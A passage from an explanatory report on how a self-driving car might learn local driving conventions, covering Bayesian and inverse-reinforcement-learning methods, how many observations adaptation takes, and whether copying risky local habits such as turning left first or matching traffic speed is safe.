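In another experiment, three newcomers learned only from one another. They converged on norms that none of them had started with, many of which served no purpose, such as a ban on moving while facing east. Robot cars from the same company could create a convention in the same way, so a car should exclude other robot cars' behavior when it infers the norms of local people.

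### One driver's habit and the town's convention

The odds calculation also goes wrong when a car sees the same driver more than once. Suppose each driver either always yields or never does. In towns with the convention, 70% always yield, and elsewhere 10% do. Four yields by different drivers still give a probability of 0.992 that the town has the convention, but four by the same driver give only 0.27, because the last three add no information about the town.

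Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, developed a *hierarchical* model for a similar problem in language, where a word may be one person's habit or something the whole community understands. The model has two levels. Θ describes the community, and φ_k describes one partner, k. After observing that partner's behavior, D_k, the learner updates both:

P(φ_k, Θ | D_k) ∝ P(D_k | φ_k) P(φ_k | Θ) P(Θ)

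From right to left, the formula multiplies the prior for the community by the probability of such a partner in that community and by the probability that such a partner would behave as observed. One partner's behavior can change φ_k a lot while barely changing Θ. The estimate for the community changes a lot only when several partners behave alike.

Hawkins and colleagues call this *partial pooling* and compare it with two simpler models. *Complete pooling* ignores who did what, and *no pooling* starts afresh with each person. After four yields by one driver, the three models would predict:

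| Model | The same driver yields again | A new driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | Certain | 13% |
| Complete pooling | 70% | 70% |
| Partial pooling | Certain | 26% |

To test whether people generalize in this way, Hawkins and colleagues put 92 participants into groups of four. Each participant played 16 rounds with every other member of the group, taking turns to describe abstract shapes so that the partner could pick out the right one. Descriptions got shorter as two partners played together, then longer again with a new partner, as if the speaker suspected that a stranger wouldn't understand the old labels. But the first descriptions given to each new partner also got shorter from one partner to the next, by about 18% if the analysis used natural logarithms.

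Only the partial-pooling model predicted all three changes. The complete-pooling model predicted no return to longer descriptions, and the no-pooling model predicted that speakers would be equally wordy with every stranger. The experiment therefore supports the two-level structure, but it can't supply probabilities for traffic, because its participants were cooperating, knew who their partner was, and found out after each round whether they had succeeded.

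Hawkins and colleagues suggest that complete pooling may be good enough for anonymous drivers on a highway. A car in a large town will rarely meet the same driver twice, so it loses little by ignoring identities. A hospital delivery robot that meets the same dozen nurses every day would lose much more, because it could wrongly conclude from one nurse who always kept left that the whole hospital did.

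The model also gives old observations less weight, so that the learner can adapt to a partner who changes. It raises the probability of an observation made τ rounds ago to the power β^τ, with β between 0 and 1. The first simulations set β to 0.8, which would discount old observations too quickly for learning the norms of a whole town. The total weight of all past observations could never exceed that of five recent ones. After four yields, the probability that the town has the convention would be 0.94 instead of 0.992, and even after years in a town that has it, the probability would hover around 0.9. With β at 0.98, the limit is 50 observations, and the car would still eventually detect that the convention had died out.

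### Learning what people are not allowed to do

Oldenburg and Tan generated their 68 candidates from a fixed set of conditions. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* can search a much larger set. It starts from a known reward, such as reaching a destination quickly, and infers which states or actions people are avoiding on the way.

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a traveler who takes the longer of two routes across a river because a lion is on the shorter route's bridge. An observer who doesn't know about the lion can still infer from the detour that something rules out that bridge.

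In the maximum-entropy version, the probability of a trajectory τ that obeys a set of constraints C is

p(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z_C

and any trajectory that breaks a constraint has a probability of zero. Z_C adds up only the trajectories that C allows. Adding a constraint makes Z_C smaller, which makes the observed trajectories more probable as long as none of them breaks it.

Suppose a residential street would save drivers 2 points over the main road. If the street is open to them, 12% will still take the main road. If a local norm keeps through traffic off the street, all of them will. Each driver seen taking the main road therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 8. But a single driver who cuts through the street reduces the norm's probability to zero, even though people sometimes break real norms.

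Almost any extra constraint improves the fit, so these methods need a way to limit how many they add. Anwar and colleagues use a neural network to score how likely each action is to be allowed, and add a training term that favors as few constraints as possible. They report that the learned constraints carry over to agents with different bodies or goals. A car would need this because it has to obey the norms of drivers whose destinations differ from its own.

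Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, assign forbidden behavior a cost separate from the reward. They explain that people may avoid a place because it is forbidden or because it has nothing they want. Ordinary IRL gives both kinds of place a low reward, so an agent with a different goal could break a norm without any warning. Their method trains an agent to pursue the known reward, then raises the cost of whatever that agent does more often than the demonstrators. It also works when actions have uncertain outcomes, as they do in traffic, and it can allow a small amount of forbidden behavior. However, the demonstrators in their tests were programs trained to obey known constraints, and their behavior is much less noisy than that of real drivers.

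More recent work deals with people who want different things. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that cautious and aggressive drivers are subject to the same speed limits. Their algorithm sorts unlabeled trajectories into groups, infers a reward for each group, and adds a constraint only if it makes the behavior of all the groups together more probable. This test applies the idea that norms are shared, because if only one group avoids a place, that group probably just dislikes it.

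Shah and colleagues tried this on a small grid with 20 trajectories, half from a simulated traveler that preferred grass and half from one that preferred rocks. The algorithm correctly inferred that the water was off limits. It also marked several ordinary squares as forbidden because neither traveler had visited them, much as Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer did with the dirty river. The algorithm treats a square as a possible constraint only if nobody entered it, so one careless driver could keep it from learning a real norm.

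*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need many demonstrations and seeks out informative ones. A car can't ask bystanders for demonstrations, but it could similarly watch most closely at intersections where its candidate norms predict different behavior. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses inferred constraints to build a safety filter. A false constraint would make such a filter too cautious, which is usually safer than missing a real constraint.

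### When the true norm is not on the list

Bayes' rule only compares the candidate norms on the list with one another, so if the true norm is missing, the car can become almost certain of a false one.

Suppose local drivers generally yield to a left-turning car only if it has edged past the stop line. Forty percent of left-turning cars do this, and oncoming drivers yield to 90% of them and to 10% of the others, or 42% overall. The car's list of hypotheses has only two entries: the ordinary convention, under which drivers yield 70% of the time, and no convention, under which they yield 10% of the time.

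After 50 encounters with 21 yields, the car assigns the ordinary convention a probability of 0.998. With these two candidates, any yield rate above 36% would eventually bring that probability close to 1. If the car then waited behind the stop line to turn left, it would predict that seven in ten oncoming drivers would let it go, when only one in ten would.

The car can catch this mistake by checking whether its favored candidate fits the data. The ordinary convention predicts 35 yields in 50 encounters, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the observed 21 is more than four standard deviations too low. The hypothesis that there is no convention predicts 5 yields, which is even further off.

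Developers could also put "some other pattern" on the list from the start. If this entry has a prior probability of 1% and treats every yield rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, its probability rises to 99% after the same 50 encounters. That result shows that the list is missing something, so the car can keep to its safe default, but it doesn't identify edging forward as the missing factor.

A language model might be able to suggest the missing norm. Oldenburg and Tan propose using language models to supply priors over norms that people can express in words, which would cover many more norms than developers could list by hand. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *NormGym* that getting a language model to weigh evidence properly is harder than getting it to suggest norms.

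Li and colleagues placed language models in simulated cafés, shops and other places with 6 to 10 agents in each. Each place had one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as a particular shape of queue, so the models couldn't rely on what they had learned about ordinary manners from their training text. A red X appeared on any agent that broke the norm. After 200 steps, the researchers froze the model's belief about the norm and tested the model in new situations.

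The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without breaking the norm 55.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 44.0% of the time, but 90.7% of the time when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not inferring the norm. People did so 88.0% of the time, though this figure uses only the best performance recorded for each norm.

The models learned mostly from their own penalties, less from seeing others penalized, and almost nothing from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol held the false hypothesis that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents act against it 173 times without penalty but revised the hypothesis only after being penalized itself. Every real violation brought a penalty, so a Bayesian learner given this fact would have rejected the hypothesis after the first unpenalized move. Fine-tuning a small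 model raised its success rate on norms it had not trained on from 0% to 13.7%, but barely changed how much it learned from others.

Learning by being penalized is a poor method for a car, since the penalty for a wrong left turn could be a collision. It would be sensible for the language model to propose candidate norms and for the car to weigh them using Bayes' rule, though Li and colleagues did not test this combination. A norm that the model proposes after seeing 50 encounters will tend to fit those encounters whether or not it is real, so the car should give it a low prior and count only what drivers do afterward as evidence.

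## How many observations adaptation takes

Four yields in a row were enough for the car to infer that the town has the left-turn convention, but even in such a town, the chance that the first four drivers all yield is only about one in four. The average number of encounters the car needs depends on how much evidence a typical encounter provides. The left-turn numbers in this section are again invented.

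### The sequential test

Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. A yield adds ln 7, or 1.95, to the logarithm of the odds, and a refusal subtracts ln 3, or 1.10. The unit is the *nat*. In a town with the convention, 70% of drivers yield, so an average encounter adds

0.7 ln 7 − 0.3 ln 3 = 1.03 nats

Raising the probability from 0.05 to 0.95 takes 5.89 nats, which is about 6 encounters. Raising it to 0.999 takes 9.85 nats, or about 10 encounters. In general,

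average number of encounters ≈ required change in log odds / average log likelihood ratio

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential test from which this calculation comes. The observer continues until the evidence crosses an upper or lower boundary, rather than fixing the number of observations in advance. The division uses a lemma, given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Average sample number*, that the average total equals the average contribution of one observation times the average number of observations.

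The result is slightly too low because the evidence usually overshoots the boundary. Three yields in a row leave the car just short of 0.95, and a fourth takes it well past. Averaging over the possible sequences of yields and refusals gives 6.8 encounters to reach 0.95 and 10.5 to reach 0.999. The car reaches 0.95 within five encounters about half the time, but needs more than ten about 12% of the time.

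The lower boundary is the probability at which the car can stop allowing for the convention. It was 0.0034 in the earlier example without rear-end collisions. An average encounter in an ordinary town subtracts 0.79 nats from the log-odds, so the probability takes three or four encounters to fall from 0.05 to that boundary.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. To learn faster, the car therefore needs a better prior or encounters that distinguish the two kinds of town more clearly, as the next table shows, rather than a better way to weigh the same encounters.

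| Drivers who yield with the convention | Drivers who yield without it | Nats per encounter | Encounters to reach 0.95 | Encounters to reach 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.76 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 70% | 10% | 1.03 | 5.7 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.51 | 11.5 | 19.3 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.34 | 17.4 | 29.1 |

With the original rates, demanding odds ten times as high requires just 2.2 more encounters, but these protect the car only against an unlucky run of encounters. Suppose a town has no convention but its drivers are unusually polite, and 40% of them yield. A car that expects 10% to yield in towns without the convention will gain 0.12 nats of evidence for the convention per encounter. Its confidence that the convention exists will pass 0.95 after about 49 encounters and 0.999 after about 83, so the stricter threshold delays the false adoption without preventing it.

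### From encounters to hours

The car can learn from an encounter only if a left-turner and a driver going straight are both first in line, the light has no arrow, and the car can see what happens. If it sees four such encounters an hour, six take 90 minutes and ten take two and a half hours. A car that is passing through will have left by then. A fleet of 50 cars that shared their observations could collect six in about two minutes.

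Some situations are much rarer. Suppose a car sees other drivers respond to an approaching ambulance once every 50 hours of driving, and again needs six observations. Collecting them would take 300 hours of driving, which is about ten months for a private car that drives an hour a day, or 20 days for a taxi that drives 15 hours a day. Traffic codes cover ambulances, so the car has a reasonable default in the meantime.

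Seeing every relevant situation even once can take a long time. A proof in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows how the rarest one sets the pace. If there are S situations and the rarest turns up in a fraction p of trajectories, the probability of still having missed at least one after N trajectories is at most

S (1 − p)^N

If there are 20 kinds of situation and the rarest occurs on one trip in 200, lowering this limit to 5% takes about 1,200 trips, or about 20 months at two trips a day.

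### A queue is not many witnesses

The sequential test assumes that encounters are independent once the type of town is fixed. Suppose the car watches ten green lights at one intersection. The ten drivers who reach the front of the oncoming queue all face the same traffic beyond the intersection, and those farther back have watched the drivers ahead let someone turn, so their choices will be more alike than those of ten drivers from different parts of town.

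Survey researchers have the same problem when they question many people from one school or one clinic. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, the *design effect*, which is 1 + ρ(m − 1). Here m is the number of people in the group and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Dividing by it gives the number of independent people the group is worth:

effective number = m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

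| Correlation | Ten drivers count as | Any number counts as at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If drivers' behavior has a correlation of 1, observing a second driver adds no information. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* similarly notes that if all patients in a practice were identical, there would be no reason to measure more than one.

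The correction can change the car's conclusion. If seven of the ten drivers yield, a car that treats them as independent gains 10.3 nats of evidence and raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.9994. With a correlation of 0.3, the ten count as only 2.7 independent drivers and provide 2.8 nats, which raises the probability to 0.46. Even if the car watched that intersection all week and 70% of drivers kept yielding, the probability would not exceed 0.62. Observing one driver at each of six intersections would give the car more evidence than observing a hundred drivers at the same one.

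The formula is only approximate here, because it assumes that every pair of drivers is equally correlated and it was made for the precision of an average, not for log odds. The 0.3 is also a guess. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations in practice between 0 and 0.20, but drivers who can see one another may well be more alike than students in a seminar. A better model would add a level for the intersection, between the levels for the driver and the town, as Hawkins and colleagues' model separates a partner from a community. If the car can detect the cause of the agreement, such as a traffic jam, the model should include that cause directly.

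### Learning a whole reward function takes longer

Six encounters are enough to choose between two hypotheses if the car already knows the yield rate under each. Estimating an unknown rate takes many more. If drivers yield 70% of the time, the car needs 84 independent encounters to estimate that rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. At four encounters an hour, that takes 21 hours. Inferring a reward function means estimating several such quantities at once.

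*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves how quickly that error shrinks when the learned reward is a weighted sum of known features. It measures error as the average number of nats per trajectory separating the learned behavior from the real behavior, the same kind of quantity as the 1.03 nats above. After n trajectories, the error beyond what the best reward of that form would leave falls in proportion to 1/n, while earlier guarantees for IRL fell only as 1/√n. Cutting the guaranteed error to a tenth therefore takes 10 times as many trajectories instead of 100 times.

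The squared error in the feature weights also falls as 1/n, so halving the error takes four times the data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found a nearly matching lower limit for cases where the environment is deterministic and the true reward has the assumed form, so no method could learn much faster in those cases.

In imitation learning, where the learner only has to perform as well as the expert, ordinary human inconsistency increases the number of demonstrations needed. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that earlier theory on choosing which demonstrations to request assumed a perfectly rational expert, whom the learner needs to observe only once in each state. In known minimums listed by *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), halving the allowed shortfall in performance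 doubles the number of demonstrations needed if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and quadruples it if the expert's choices vary.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) includes the noise explicitly. Even if the learner can consult the expert as it goes, in the worst case it needs at least

n ≥ η H / (512 (1 − η)² ε²)

trajectories, where η is the expert's noise level, H the number of steps and ε the allowed shortfall. Raising η from 0.1 to 0.3 makes this minimum five times as large. The 512 in the denominator makes the bound too loose to predict an actual number of drivers, and a worst-case result may not apply to a simple convention. It does suggest that a method tested on programs that act almost perfectly will need more data from people.

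### Updating before the trajectory ends

Most IRL methods wait for a complete trajectory before learning from it. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) updates the learned reward after every step. Its motivating example is a gunman moving through a building, whose destination rescuers need to infer before he arrives. A self-driving car has a milder version of this problem when an oncoming driver starts to creep forward and the car must infer what the driver intends to do.

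Their algorithm, MERIT-IRL, gives each observed action a loss:

L_t(θ) = −γ^t ln π_θ(a_t | s_t) + ½ λ γ^t ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is large when the current reward parameters θ make the action a_t improbable in state s_t. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes moving far from θ̄, a starting point that the algorithm learned from related tasks. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later steps count for less.

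After each observed step, the algorithm improves its policy once and then simulates two trajectories. One starts where the person started. The other keeps the person's steps so far and fills in the rest with the learned policy. The algorithm compares the two and adjusts the reward once. If it compared only the observed steps, it would treat the latest one as the end of the journey.

Liu and Zhu tested this on simulated robots that had to hold a target speed. On one of them, HalfCheetah, the learner performed about as well as the expert after watching 400 of 1,000 steps. It needed more than 900 steps without the learned starting point, and when it did not fill in the steps it had yet to see, it still performed worse than the expert after all 1,000. In a simulated building, the learner reached a gunman's goal every time after seeing 80 of his 140 steps, and it matched a simulated investor after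 140 of 252 trading days.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method adapts, because the test speeds all lay between 1.5 and 2, well inside the range of 0 to 3 covered by the robots' 50 training tasks. A town with an unfamiliar convention might fall outside the training range. The steps of one trajectory also all come from one driver, so however finely the car divides them, it has still observed only one of the town's drivers. Learning within a trajectory would help the car respond to the driver opposite much more than it would help it reach the count of six sooner.

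### What low regret does and does not guarantee

*Regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters chosen in hindsight. For linear rewards, Liu and Zhu prove that expected regret after T steps is at most a constant plus another constant times (ln T + 1). If those constants were 0 and 1, expected regret would be at most 5.6 after 100 steps (0.056 per step) and 10.2 after 10,000 steps (0.001 per step).

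For more complex rewards, the bound is on *local regret*, which adds up the steepness of the average loss at each step. Its average also shrinks toward zero, so the parameters tend toward a point where small changes no longer help, though a very different reward might still fit better.

Both guarantees are weaker than they sound because later steps are discounted. If γ is 0.99, the 500th step has less than 1% of the weight of the first, so a learner could predict late steps badly without adding much regret.

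More importantly, the loss measures how well the model predicts the person it is watching, while the harm depends on what the car does with the prediction. Suppose oncoming drivers let a left-turner go first 99% of the time, and the car's model predicts exactly that. The model's regret is zero, because no model could predict better from the same information. But a car that always turned first because of this prediction would still pull out in front of a driver who was not yielding once in every hundred turns, on average.

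The bound also allows most of the regret to come early, when the car has just arrived and has the least data on local norms. To limit harm during learning, the developers need a separate constraint on the car's actions, such as a safety filter or the safe default.

### How fast learners have adapted in tests

Liu and Zhu's learners watched simulated experts. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer learned most of its norms in 300 steps, but in a simulated orchard. Lu and colleagues used recordings of real drivers, but they fitted their model to 1.33% of the Chinese data offline. None of these figures is an adaptation time measured on a real vehicle or robot, and simulated steps do not convert into minutes on a street.

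A learner can also stop adapting while evidence is still coming in. In the NormGym simulation, Li and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each agent's stated belief matched the hidden norm. The stronger models' beliefs improved rapidly over the first 50 of 200 steps, then mostly leveled off short of the right answer, even though the models kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties they could have learned from. The sequential test gives the number of encounters needed by an observer that uses each one fully. A language model of this kind could take far longer or never learn the norm.

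### What more watching cannot settle

Sometimes even an ideal observer could not tell two explanations apart, however many observations it had. If both predict exactly the same behavior, as with the courteous and the worried driver at a single intersection, every observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds zero nats of evidence. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a long-standing difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning.

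Some of these ambiguities are harmless. Adding 5 points to the reward for both waiting and going doesn't change what a driver, or a car with that reward, would do. Ambiguity about the scale of the rewards is a bigger problem. In the maximum-entropy model, a driver with twice the rewards and twice the randomness of another driver behaves exactly the same way. A car could therefore learn that a driver values courtesy at 3 points without knowing how those points compare with its own 1,000-point penalty for a crash.

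Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's fast rate does not remove the problem, because their measure of error gives less importance to combinations of feature weights that are harder to estimate from the data, and none to combinations that never affect behavior.

Watching people comply also can't show whether they would object to a breach. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) describe how men of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, use only dark feathers for their arrows and smoke every part, although smoking the feathers seems to serve no practical purpose. An observer could take these habits for technique or superstition. The best evidence that they are norms is that the others mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers.

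Robots and vehicles rarely see people react to violations of a strong norm, because hardly anyone breaks it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* includes detecting prohibitions without any enforcement among its research questions. A driverless car also can't observe how local people react to a driverless car turning first if none has ever done so there.

Language models have trouble telling enforced norms from other habits, even when enforcement is visible. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer model debated exam questions with two others. The two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden norm, such as including a particular symbol, and otherwise answered "No response." A newcomer with only a record of its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm. Adding software that inferred the norm and edited the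 newcomer's messages helped a good deal, though unevenly. But when the others also had unenforced habits, such as using the made-up word "velmish", the newcomer copied those too, and kept copying them when Wynn and colleagues penalized it for doing so. Versions that took refusals into account copied somewhat less.

Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result with GPT-5.6 Sol. They tested it on eight norms it had learned perfectly, but gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit as well. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and its success rate stayed at 100% for six of the eight. However, these norms were already easy for it, and a red X immediately showed who had broken one. Feedback such as "no response" or a horn on a busy street doesn't identify what was wrong.

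### Harmless rules as evidence

Harmless rules give an observer more chances to see how a group enforces its norms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "important" if following it brings a direct material benefit to someone else, and "silly" if it doesn't, as with many dress codes.

In their model, members of a group meet in pairs, and a rule governs each meeting. One member would suffer from a breach of an important rule, and the other is a bystander who either always punishes breaches or never does. "Bystander" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, because everyone in the model can see which type the person is. Members benefit from belonging to the group only if more than half of its members are punishers. Nobody knows the share of punishers at first, so members update their estimates with each meeting, and they can leave for good.

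Silly rules add meetings without replacing any important ones. If nine in ten meetings involve silly rules, a member sees 100 bystanders in the time it would otherwise take to see 10. If 60% of bystanders punish and the member starts from the weak prior used in the simulations, the estimate of that share has a standard deviation of about 0.14 after 10 bystanders and about 0.05 after 100. A member who has seen 100 can usually tell 60% from 50%.

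Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 in which members had suddenly become unsure how many others were punishers. When the true share was 60% and signaling a willingness to punish was a small burden, about 75% of the groups in which silly rules governed nine in ten meetings survived 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members left. Surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilizing. When the true share was only 40%, so leaving was the right decision, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner. Silly rules helped only when members were uncertain of the share and signaling was a small burden. When members already knew the share well, the rules burdened them without any benefit. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) later applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

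The members of these simulated groups know all the rules from the start and learn only how many people enforce them, so the simulations don't show that silly rules help a newcomer discover what the rules are. Silly rules could still help a car interpret silence. Suppose a car sees a driver refuse to yield to a left-turner and, taking that refusal into account, thinks there is a 50% chance that the town has a norm of yielding. Nobody honks. If local drivers honk at 20% of breaches, and at 2% of refusals where no norm exists, the silence lowers the probability of the norm to 45%. If they honk at 80% of breaches instead, the silence lowers it to 17%. Watching how people react to small, frequent breaches, such as being slow to move off at a green light, would help the car estimate how often local drivers honk at breaches.

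That inference assumes that people who enforce small rules also enforce the ones that matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built this assumption into their model by giving each group member a single type for all rules, but drivers who honk at a slow start may not object to a dangerous turn. A car also needs different priors for the two kinds of rule, because important rules should vary between places only when there is a reason, while silly ones can vary without one. It should therefore need less evidence to revise its estimate of where people wait than of whether they stop for pedestrians.

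## Whether to adopt a locally risky convention

After about ten encounters, the car may estimate a 99.9% probability that drivers in the town let the first left-turner go. When it is turning left itself, it still has to decide whether to go first. More evidence about the town won't settle that, because a widely followed convention can still be a bad one to adopt.

### Turning first, worked through

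The figures in this example are invented. Turning first saves the car 15 seconds, worth $0.08 at $20 an hour. Even in a town with the convention, 30% of oncoming drivers don't yield. Suppose that one such case in 10,000 ends in a crash that costs $100,000. The expected cost of each turn is

0.3 × (1/10,000) × $100,000 = $3

which is 36 times what the car gains.

A higher probability that the convention exists hardly helps. Where it doesn't exist, 90% of oncoming drivers don't yield, and the expected cost rises to $9. At a probability of 0.95, the car loses an average of $3.22 per turn after subtracting the time saved, and at certainty it still loses $2.92. Waiting is better at any probability, so turning first has no adoption threshold, whereas holding back for other left-turners was worthwhile at a probability of a few percent.

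The real figures could be quite different. The table shows how much each one would have to change, with the others held fixed, for turning first to break even.

| Figure | Assumed | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming drivers who don't yield | 30% | 0.8% |
| Such cases that end in a crash | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 360,000 |
| Cost of a crash | $100,000 | $2,800 |
| Value of time | $20 an hour | $720 an hour |

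On a narrow street, one car waiting to turn left can block everyone behind it, so the total time saved is more than that car's own 15 seconds. But 36 vehicles would each have to save 15 seconds to make up the $3.

An invitation matters much more. If the oncoming driver waves the car through, and only one in 500 drivers who wave then goes anyway, the expected cost falls to $0.02, less than the value of the time. But the car has to be sure that the wave was meant for it, and only the driver who waved has agreed to wait. A driver in a second oncoming lane may not have noticed, and pedestrians may be stepping into the street that the car is about to enter. If the car can't see all of them, it should stay where it is.

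### The case for fitting in

People who want self-driving cars to drive like locals usually argue that it makes the cars more predictable, as Salesky did at Argo AI. An oncoming driver who expects the car to turn may wait for it. If the car waits too, the driver may give up and set off just as the car starts to turn, causing a collision that a local driver would have avoided by turning when expected.

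This danger is real, but the car can also avoid it by staying well behind the middle of the intersection with its wheels straight, which shows the other driver that it isn't about to go. In a town with the convention, a courteous driver who waits for the car loses a few seconds. The other 30% of drivers, who were never going to wait, don't have to react to the car at all.

A stronger argument is that unusual driving is dangerous even when it is legal. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, cites research in which rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022. It also notes that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, investigated the robotaxi company Cruise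 in 2023 after complaints that its cars braked hard unnecessarily and other vehicles ran into them.

The 58% is hard to interpret without the equivalent share for human drivers on the same streets, and it comes from research on intersections, where rear-end crashes are common anyway. Cruise's cars were miscalculating, and NHTSA closed its investigation in August 2024 after a software recall to correct the fault. Making the cars brake more smoothly did not require teaching them a risky habit.

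Cautious cars can also block traffic. The same background paper describes a January 2023 letter in which San Francisco's county transportation authority objected to Waymo's plans for commercial service across the city. The authority complained that driverless cars were stopping in traffic lanes for several minutes to hours. Such stops are a good reason to build cars that keep moving, but a car that waits for a gap before turning left is doing what drivers in most towns expect.

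### Whether matching the speed of traffic is safer

The best-known evidence that deviation is dangerous concerns speed. The Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998) reports that Solomon studied 10,000 drivers on 600 miles of rural highway in 1964 and found a U-shaped curve, with crash rates lowest near the average speed of traffic and higher for drivers who went much faster or much slower. Cirillo found a similar curve on interstates in 1968, using only crashes between vehicles traveling in the same direction. If the curve is right, a car that keeps to the limit while everyone else speeds makes the road more dangerous, and it was sensible for the copying car to speed up with simulated traffic.

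The theory behind the curve is plausible. Hauer showed in 1971 that a driver traveling at the median speed passes, or is passed by, the fewest vehicles. Every overtaking is a chance for a conflict, so a slow driver creates more of these chances than one at the median speed.

But the early studies had serious faults. They relied on police officers, drivers and third parties to estimate the speeds of crashed vehicles. Many of the slow vehicles that crashed were slowing to turn or had just joined the road, while the researchers measured ordinary traffic away from intersections and driveways. A driver hit from behind while waiting to turn left could therefore appear in the data as someone who chose to drive slowly.

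Errors in estimating crashed vehicles' speeds can produce a U-shaped risk curve on their own. Davis, Davuluri and Pei (2006), in *A Case Control Study of Speed and Crash Risk*, credit White and Wilson with showing this in 1970. In an invented example, traffic averages 60 mph with a standard deviation of 5 mph, and speed has no effect on crashes, so crashed vehicles have the same distribution of true speeds as other traffic. If the errors in investigators' estimates also have a standard deviation of 5 mph, the estimated speeds of crashed vehicles have a standard deviation of about 7 mph. A much larger share of crashed vehicles than of other traffic then appears to have been traveling at 45 or 75 mph, and a researcher would conclude that those speeds were nine times as risky as 60 mph.

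To measure speeds better than earlier studies had, investigators in Indiana studied 114 crashes with trained crash teams and sensors in the pavement. Turning vehicles were involved in 44% of the crashes. When West and Dunn excluded those crashes in their 1971 analysis, risk hardly changed within 15 mph of the average speed. Vehicles traveling much faster or slower than that still had six times the average risk, although the sample of 216 vehicles can't have included many at those speeds.

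In Adelaide, Kloeden and colleagues reconstructed more than 150 injury crashes in 60 km/h zones and compared the cars' speeds with those of other cars at the same places and times. Risk was lowest at or below the median speed and climbed steeply above it. Nearly 25% of the crashed cars had been going faster than 72 km/h, compared with 2% of ordinary traffic. Based on those percentages, the odds of an injury crash were roughly 16 times as high for a car going faster than 72 km/h as for a slower one.

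Davis and colleagues also found no U-shaped curve in crashes where a vehicle ran off the road. This is weaker evidence against Solomon than it looks, because they had only ten usable crashes from Adelaide and ten from Minnesota, and crashes where a vehicle leaves the road by itself are the least likely to result from a difference in speed between vehicles. Still, IIHS, an American road-safety institute, points out that nearly half of the crashes in which vehicle occupants die involve a single vehicle, so matching the speed of traffic would do little to prevent them.

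SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, currently says that driving faster than average raises a driver's risk, while driving slower does not change it. SWOV attributes the older results partly to slow, maneuvering cars. It considers separately whether roads with larger differences in speed have more crashes. A European review, *Speed and speeding* (2026), still counts differences between vehicles' speeds as an important influence on crash risk.

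These two positions are compatible, because a slow car might provoke a bad overtaking maneuver and a crash between two other vehicles, which a study of the slow driver's own crashes would miss. The argument also still appears in policy. In July 2025, two American agencies withdrew proposals to require speed limiters on heavy trucks, in a Federal Register notice titled *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025). The trade magazine FleetOwner reports that the agencies cited the effect of speed differences on crash rates, among other things. Their main objection was that the earlier research had significant gaps, which is not the same as finding that slower trucks are more dangerous.

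For the car, the danger of matching traffic is clearer than the benefit. *Emotional driving* (2026), a study of speeding after sports events, cites Kloeden's finding that the risk of a casualty crash in urban areas can double with every 5 km/h above the limit. Matching traffic at 10 km/h over the limit would then quadruple the risk. This may overstate the risk when everyone is speeding, because the median speed in Kloeden's data was close to the limit. But crashes are more severe at higher speeds in any traffic, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. A car has 69% more of it at 65 mph than at 50 mph.

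The car should therefore stay within the limit, keep to a slower lane when there is one, and avoid driving much slower than everyone else. None of the evidence on speed supports turning first. Cars waiting at an intersection for a gap are among the cases the critics removed from Solomon's curve.

### The people who bear the risk

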